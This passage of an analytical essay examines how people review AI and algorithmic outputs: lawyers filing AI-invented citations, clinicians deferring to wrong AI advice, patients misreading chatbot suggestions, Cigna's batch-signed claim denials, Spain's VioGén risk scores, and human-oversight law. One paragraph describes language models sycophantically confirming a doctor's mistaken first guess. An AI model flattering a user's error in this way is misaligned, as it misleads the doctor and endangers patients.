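*Lexos* shows how much harder the third question can be. The parties had agreed on a two-part definition of "cursor image" in the patents, and Lexos's expert had used only the first part. The other side asked the court to exclude his evidence. Lexos replied that courts consistently allow such evidence if the expert's method is sound, and cited a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*. One passage of that decision allows an expert's evidence despite objections, but those objections did not concern a wrong definition. In a footnote, the appeal court approved the exclusion of evidence that relied on a wrong reading of the patent. A hurried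 reader could find the first passage and conclude that the citation was good. Telling the two passages apart takes some knowledge of patent law.

Correcting the errors that are easy to detect can make the others less noticeable. After opponents exposed the false quotations in *Leiske*, the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. It attributed to one real decision a principle about company managers' financial interests that the decision does not contain. Software that checks whether cases and quotations exist would not have caught that error.

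Lawyers often argue that the law they stated was correct even if the citation was not. Copeland and his colleagues did so, and Forey's side compared her citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The argument has some merit when other cases support the same point, as the *Lacey* lawyers said they did. But nobody can tell that the law is correct until someone finds a real authority for it, which is the work the lawyer skipped. In *Lexos*, some of the law stated was wrong too.

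An argument can also be wrong without misusing any case. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case decided in August 2026, Choe-Groves describes a brief in which AI had proposed a meaning for the patent's terms that contradicted the client's position. The lawyer knew that position but had skipped the page while editing. When he noticed the error, he told the other side and the court, and the judge did not penalise him. A lawyer who did not know the client's position could have read the page carefully and missed the error.

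Forey may have been closer to being truly unable to evaluate the work. Her document said that the law required the council to provide temporary housing, when the statute said only that it "may". She told the paralegal that she was still learning and asked for someone to review her reply to the council. The law centre relied on barristers for specialist knowledge. Forey and the law centre could both have looked up the five cases, but it is less clear that either could have judged the whole argument. The guidance for English judges, which Sharp quotes, is sensible here. It says that AI may help to remind people of material they would recognise as correct, but is a poor way to find new information that they cannot verify independently.

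When the lawyer who signs a filing cannot evaluate its argument, the opposing lawyers are usually the best remaining check. They know the field, do their own research and want to find mistakes. Opponents exposed the errors in *Ayinde*, *Lexos* and *Leiske*. But in *IBSpot.com* the opponents pointed out only one false quotation, while the judge counted at least eight false citations. In *Disruptive Resources* they wrote a serious answer to the mistaken argument and later had to withdraw it.

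This check also weakens if both sides rely on AI. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal court in Mississippi ordered the lawyers on both sides to explain invented citations. A judge can find invented cases easily, but will have much more trouble noticing a decisive case that both sides' AI tools missed. The lawyers may not have broken any rule by omitting it, since an English solicitor has to tell the court only about the relevant cases he is aware of.

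## Doctors and patients acting on AI advice

A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) may have to wait for a biopsy, or for the woman's next screening, to find out who was right, whereas a lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up. Experiments over the past two decades show that radiologists are worse at catching the computer's mistakes than one would hope, given their years of training in judging the same images.

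### Cancers the computer did not mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader to examine. An earlier British trial had found that the program made no significant difference, on average, to how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they called back for tests. To study what happened when the program failed, Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the program had missed. It had marked nothing in nine of those and only the wrong places in the other eleven.

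Twenty readers who knew the program from the earlier trial judged these cases with its marks visible. They did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks, to see whether the cases were simply hard.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
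| Cancer, not marked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, not marked | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Readers caught 46% of the cancers the program failed to mark when they worked without it, but only 21% when they could see that it had marked nothing.

The comparison is limited because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random and only nine cancers were unmarked. Experienced readers also thought that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% and 54%. The first group also seems to have been more reluctant to call anyone back, since the table shows that it caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers too. If that reluctance accounts for nine points of the difference for marked and unmarked cancers alike, about 16 of the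 25 points on unmarked cancers could be due to the lack of marks.

The program placed about two marks on an average case, and most healthy cases had at least one. Readers may have learned that a film with no marks was usually healthy, and stopped searching early. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that other readers saw an abnormality but took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Those readers would have been using the program to diagnose, which its designers never meant it to do.

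*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

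### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

Many doctors who read X-rays are not radiologists. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

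Both groups did far worse when the advice was wrong. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both of those cases wrong, and only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI but followed it just as often, so a doctor's stated scepticism about AI is poor evidence that the doctor is checking the advice.

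The ratings also show that the task was much harder for doctors outside radiology. Radiologists marked wrong advice down by one point on the rating scale, while the other doctors marked it down by only 0.4. These other doctors passed on the advice partly because they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

An explanation might help them. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors similar cases, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors outside radiology by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' improvement, 3.4%, was not statistically significant.

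This time, however, all the advice was correct, so a doctor who followed it without checking would have scored 100%. The marks may have helped doctors see the abnormality, or they may only have made the advice more convincing. In the second case, marks on wrong advice would lead to more mistakes.

Expertise seems to affect how people use an AI's explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors tended to use the explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt it as their own. Even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

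### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of whether a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. Of the 50 doctors, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained almost nothing from a tool that diagnosed these cases better than they did.

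*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested the opposite danger. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

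Doctors given sound recommendations in all six cases scored 85%, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points across the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations for both, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from flawed recommendations.

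Doctors and students can also do more than pass on a model's answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than either students without one or the model alone, so they must have corrected some of its errors or used its answers selectively. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased answers from the model removed much of the gain. The less experienced doctors, who benefit most from the model, therefore also have the least knowledge of their own to rely on when it is wrong.

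Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 9,000 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model that read their notes and showed a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful.

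Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error included no effect. They estimate that the model's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans.

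An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and found the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 82 alerts contained advice that was neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to reasonable advice, which means blind obedience was not the main problem in these clinics.

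*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found no sign of copying among doctors seeing real patients. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is good evidence that the doctors were not pasting in the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence that they were evaluating those assessments, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

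### Patients who ask a chatbot

Unlike a doctor, a patient who consults a chatbot at home often doesn't know which symptoms matter or what a diagnosis implies. In an Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the others could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

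When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the people who had no model to consult. The transcripts show where the models' competence went:

1. With the full scenario in front of them, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases.
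2. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases.
3. Participants included one in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases.

About 26 points disappeared on the way into the machine and at least 34 on the way out.

Much of the first loss came from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user began with only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

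The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and then used it to test the model's suggestions, a better method that takes little medical knowledge.

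Even with perfect relaying, people would often have received the wrong advice, because the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time when given the full scenarios. Participants chose it about 43% of the time, with or without a model.

Later models know more medicine than the 2024 models in the trial, but those already recognised the conditions almost every time, so more knowledge would have done little to help them recognise more. A model that asked better questions and gave fewer wrong alternatives might help a lot. Developers can't rely on the usual tests to check this, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

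### When the AI is better than the doctor

The Kenyan officers and the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial might have done better if they had followed more of the AI's advice, although the examples so far have mostly made relaying look like a failure. Doctors also make many mistakes without AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States.

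*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. It also argues that keeping a doctor involved to correct the AI's errors is likely to make the AI perform worse.

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did significantly worse than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame the worse results partly on people's tendency, strongest among experts, to overrule an algorithm even when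 they know it is more accurate.

A simple calculation shows how costly that tendency can be. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a certain disease. The AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time, and whether one of them is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
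| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 230 patients, and the doctor is right about 40 of them. A doctor who always relays the AI's answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for one who always insists on their own. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to be almost five times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right, because the AI is right in the other 190 disagreements. For a particular patient, a doctor should overrule this AI only when more than 95% sure from their own evidence.

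By Hardwig's reasoning about experts, a doctor with good reason to believe the 95% figure can rationally relay the AI's answer.

If the AI and the doctor tend to be wrong about the same patients, the doctor is right in even fewer of their disagreements. Even in the best case for the doctor, where the two are never wrong about the same patient, the doctor is right in only one disagreement in five. Shared errors also make agreement less reliable, since the number of patients about whom both are wrong could rise from 10 to as many as 50.

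Doctors and language models can also lead each other into the same error. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a doctor who mentions a mistaken first guess may steer the model towards it, then take the model's confident reply as confirmation. It suggests, as an untested idea, that the doctor and the model each record a judgement before seeing the other's.

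The calculation leaves out facts that only the doctor has. A patient may tell the doctor something that never reaches the AI, as happened in many of the conversations that Bean and colleagues studied. A doctor who overrules the AI because of such a fact is answering a different question from the AI, so the 95% figure no longer applies.

It also treats 95% as if it held for every patient. Suppose that in some unusual group, perhaps people with a rare form of the disease or from a country with little data, the AI is right only 70% of the time and the doctor still 80%. The doctor would then be right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, and should usually overrule the AI. But it is hard to know when a patient belongs to such a group. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a system that classifies bone marrow cells to diagnose a blood cancer, which might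 do well on average but fail on the abnormal cells that are most common in aggressive disease. Gitau adds that experts disagree about borderline cells, so an accuracy of 94% means agreement with one set of expert labels, and those labels may be wrong.

Finally, a doctor who disagrees with the AI could order another test instead of obeying or overruling it. If a reliable test settled all 230 disagreements in the example, the only errors left would be the 10 that the AI and the doctor share, and overall accuracy would rise from 95% to 99%. This would take 230 extra tests, and the benefit shrinks as the AI and the doctor share more errors. But the example shows that a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still be valuable as an independent check, which Emanuel and colleagues underrate in their argument.

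Doctors' organisations reject the argument. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, who said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' preferences matter, but they do not show which kind of care works better. Both sides also have a stake in the question. Whyte represents doctors, whose work is at issue, while Medical Economics notes that one of Emanuel's co-authors runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

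Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the evidence for AI's superiority measures steps such as taking a history or naming a diagnosis, often with simulated patients. Decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that improving a step does not always improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but the rate of treatment failure did not measurably change. That trial is weak evidence against AI working alone, though, because the officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts and partly followed or ignored the rest.

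Emanuel and colleagues have some evidence from real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those under standard care took more than 56. Relaying AI advice is easiest to justify for narrow tasks like this one, where feedback is quick and measurable. Their evidence on difficult diagnoses is less persuasive. In one comparison, an AI system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

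If relaying becomes the best policy for some tasks, it will be harder to say who is responsible for the errors. A doctor who relays the AI's answer for the 1,000 patients will be wrong about 50 of them, even though the evidence supports relaying the answers. Gitau asks whether responsibility should fall on the doctor, the developer or the hospital, and finds no settled answer in law or philosophy. The hospital seems the best candidate to hold responsible for those 50 errors, since it chose the system and can measure its accuracy on its own patients. The doctor could still fairly be blamed for failing to pass on a symptom or for ignoring an obvious sign that the case was unusual.

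### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who rely on AI may gradually become worse at the task themselves. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) describes the best-known evidence, a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopies, in which they look for growths in the bowel with a camera, but the researchers examined only the colonoscopies performed without it. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using AI for other patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

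A fall of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, would matter to patients. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of it. Each period also lasted only about three months, and doctors who have performed thousands of colonoscopies are unlikely to forget so quickly what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to point one out, in which case they might recover just as quickly. The study does not show which happened, or whether the loss would grow over several years.

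People draw opposite conclusions from this risk. Emanuel and colleagues expect it to widen the gap between AI and doctors, which strengthens their case for letting AI work alone. Gitau concludes that hospitals must keep their specialists in practice, because a pathologist who rarely examines ordinary cells may lose the ability to recognize abnormal ones and so be unable to check the AI's work effectively.

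In the earlier example, the loss would do the most harm when patients are unusual or the AI is unavailable. Suppose the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, where the AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor would notice 35 of its 50 errors instead of 40, which is a fairly small loss. In the unusual group, where the AI is right only 70% of the time, the doctor used to be right in 24 of every 38 disagreements and would now be right in half of them. Without the AI, the doctor would misdiagnose 100 more patients in every 1,000 than before.

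A hospital could limit the damage by having its doctors judge some cases before they see the AI's answer. That would keep the doctors in practice and let the hospital measure how accurate they still are without the AI, which it needs to know before deciding whether to trust their answer or the AI's.

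## Officials and insurance doctors who approve automated decisions

A doctor who uses AI in a clinic can examine the patient before accepting its advice. Insurance doctors and police officers may have to approve a computer's decision about a person while knowing little more than the information the computer was given, and with many other cases waiting. Their approval is supposed to be a safeguard, but it rarely seems to change the result at the American insurer Cigna or in Spain's police forces.

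### Denials signed in batches

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, used internal records and interviews with former employees to describe how Cigna's doctors did this for some cheap tests and treatments:

1. Cigna drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each of them. It called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".
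2. After a patient had received one of these procedures, software compared the diagnosis on the claim with the list.
3. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, known as a medical director.
4. The medical director signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

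Cigna wanted PxDx because it made small claims cheap to deny, according to Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to question them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

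Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also says the software uses no algorithms or AI. Matching codes is indeed not machine learning, but a program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm by any ordinary definition.

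Cigna also disputes the account of its doctors. It says each claim without a matching code gets an individual review, with no more than 50 going to a doctor at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In a joint court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. If the figure is even roughly right, they did all this for 50 claims in about a minute, which is not believable.

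Checking whether a code is on a list does not require a doctor, which would be a better defence. But then the medical competence lies with whoever wrote the list, and the doctor's signature adds none. A doctor is useful for recognising patients to whom the list should not apply, which is hard to do without opening the file.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was such a patient. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

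Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every denial were wrong and every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand. A congressional committee pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans. ProPublica reported that patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% figure is not an error rate for PxDx, because the refusals came from a different process and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But it suggests that an insurer learns little about its errors from patients who accept a refusal.

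### What the courts and states have done

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its PxDx software complied because medical directors used it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that such a plan does not let software decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

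The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors did what ProPublica described. It also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and held that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had processed their claims another way. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected patients. The trial was set for 30 November 2027.

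The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2025, that bars insurers from relying solely on AI or algorithms to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws in 2025. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports seven more states in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen.

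These laws differ in how easily a quick signature could satisfy them. Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI output the "sole basis" of a denial, and an insurer might argue that a doctor's glance at the claim is a second basis. Texas does not let AI make such denials. Arizona's rule, *20-3103. Denial of claims; review of claims*, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. It does not mention AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. But it sets no minimum review time and requires no record of what the doctor read, so a regulator would still have to find out whether the review took place.

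### A risk score that police usually accept

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, the police ask her questions and enter her answers into a system called VioGén. The system rates the risk of another attack on five levels, from negligible to extreme. Women at the higher levels get patrols or even constant protection, while those at the lower levels get little more than follow-up calls.

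Police officers may overrule an algorithm's risk score if the evidence justifies it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times. The Star published the newspaper's investigation as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The woman in the title, Lobna Hemid, was scored as low risk in January 2022, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Police had not interviewed her neighbours or the staff of her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

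Officers have several reasons to leave the score unchanged. One police union said that in some places a single officer looks after more than 100 victims. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports critics' complaints that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the software blindly. A good reason is that the score may be better than a hurried officer's guess. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, said that investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience.

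The scores do seem to help identify women at greater risk. Spanish judicial reports give scores for 98 women killed by partners or former partners, and 55 of them (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Among women with active cases in 2024, 83% had ratings of little risk. Women with higher scores were therefore killed more often than their share of cases would predict, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. Spain's Interior Ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%, although other changes since 2007 could have contributed.

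A judge is supposed to provide a further check. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, whom VioGén had rated at negligible risk, asked for a restraining order after her husband attacked her and left her with a black eye. The judge refused, citing her score and her husband's clean criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. To the extent that the judge relied on the score, the court repeated the police assessment instead of checking it.

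Spain's Ministerio del Interior introduced a new risk assessment protocol in January 2025 through *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model abolishes the negligible level and revises the algorithms. Removing that level should prevent the most dismissive rating, but it does not in itself give officers more time or training to question the remaining ratings.

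### What an agreement rate can show

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a review that could change the result. An acceptance rate of 95% could reflect either rubber-stamping or careful review, because a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of the decisions of a machine that was right 95% of the time.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each reverse 50 of the 1,000 decisions. One examines the evidence and the other picks cases at random.

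| | Examines the evidence | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the machine | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Right decisions reversed | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | about 95 |

A third reviewer who approved everything would leave 50 errors and so do less harm than the random reviewer. To tell the reviewers apart, an organisation has to know which decisions each one changed and whether those decisions had been wrong.

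An organisation could slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many get through. It could also ask reviewers to judge a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. If officers working alone disagreed with VioGén in 20% of cases but accepted 95% of its scores once they saw them, they would be deferring to it. That could still be sensible if the scores were better than the officers' own judgement. Records of how long a review took and whether the reviewer opened the file can prove that a reviewer did not think carefully, but a long review of an opened file could still be careless.

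Nobody outside Cigna knows how often its doctors overruled the software, because the leaked spreadsheets counted only denials. But a doctor who spends about a second on a claim and never opens the file cannot have done a review that depends on the patient's condition.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, confirmed VioGén's 95% agreement rate in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database. This finding is more revealing than the agreement rate, because a woman's danger does not depend on how busy the police are. According to elDiario.es, the ministry refused Eticas access to its data, then dismissed the audit as lacking rigour because it relied on 31 interviews. The sample was small, but the ministry could settle the question with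 its own records.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Governments often answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they do not protect the public. His argument goes roughly as follows:

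1. Policies permit governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. This condition protects the public only if those people can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations of the output do not dependably help.
4. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
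5. They still make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt flawed systems that would otherwise be hard to defend.
6. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing the system.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is too strong if it means that people always fail. Students who had experienced an aid's failures in training caught most of its later omissions, and air traffic controllers coped better when they could see the data behind the advice. People can therefore oversee some systems under some conditions. But Green needs only the weaker claim that a policy cannot assume people will succeed at oversight, and the experiments support that well.

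Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse. An officer who accepts 95% of scores might still catch a few fatal mistakes that would otherwise go uncorrected. Before VioGén, police relied on their own judgement, which also failed. People may also want a human to hear their case, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. Green can accept all of this, since he does not propose to let algorithms decide alone.

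He proposes that institutions justify the arrangement before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it. Under this rule, Spain's Interior Ministry would have had to test whether officers could identify women whose scores were too low, instead of pointing out that officers were free to change the scores.

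An agency that wants a system has an interest in a favourable advance test, and officers who know they are in a trial will probably be more careful than they are a year later with 100 cases each. The justification would therefore need outside scrutiny and would have to be repeated while the system is in use. Testing first would also delay systems that are better than what they replace, which is harmful if they protect people from violence. A trial in a few police districts would reduce that harm and provide much better evidence than a laboratory test.

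### The moral crumple zone

Green's last premise draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and its designers by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a control room light indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, and public accounts blamed them heavily, although the instruments had given them a false picture of the reactor.

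The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo sees the same danger in VioGén. She told The New York Times that if the system succeeds, people will credit it, and if it fails, they will say that a human did not monitor it properly. An officer with 100 cases and little training would be easy to blame.

So far the legal claims have been against institutions, not the people who approved the decisions. Escarraman's family won a judgment against the Spanish state in 2020, and the American patients are suing Cigna. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European report on VioGén, worries that the algorithm relieves the police of responsibility for assessing a woman's situation. People can thus use an algorithm to excuse their own decisions, just as they can be blamed for the algorithm's errors. Cigna's doctors hardly fit Elish's description anyway, because each could have opened a file. Their signatures did less to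 absorb blame than to make a software match look like a medical decision, which is closer to Green's fifth premise.

Whether an approver deserves blame depends on how much control they had. A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and usually has the time and means to do it. It would be unfair to hold a police officer to the same standard if the officer lacks the training, time and authority to meet it.

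### What EU law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
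- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

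This is more demanding than a rule that somebody must sign, but it is still mostly a list of things overseers should be able to do, and it does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, because students whom Skitka taught about it still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The organisation may also lack the information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may not get enough technical detail about the model, which makes the tool harder for the employer to oversee.

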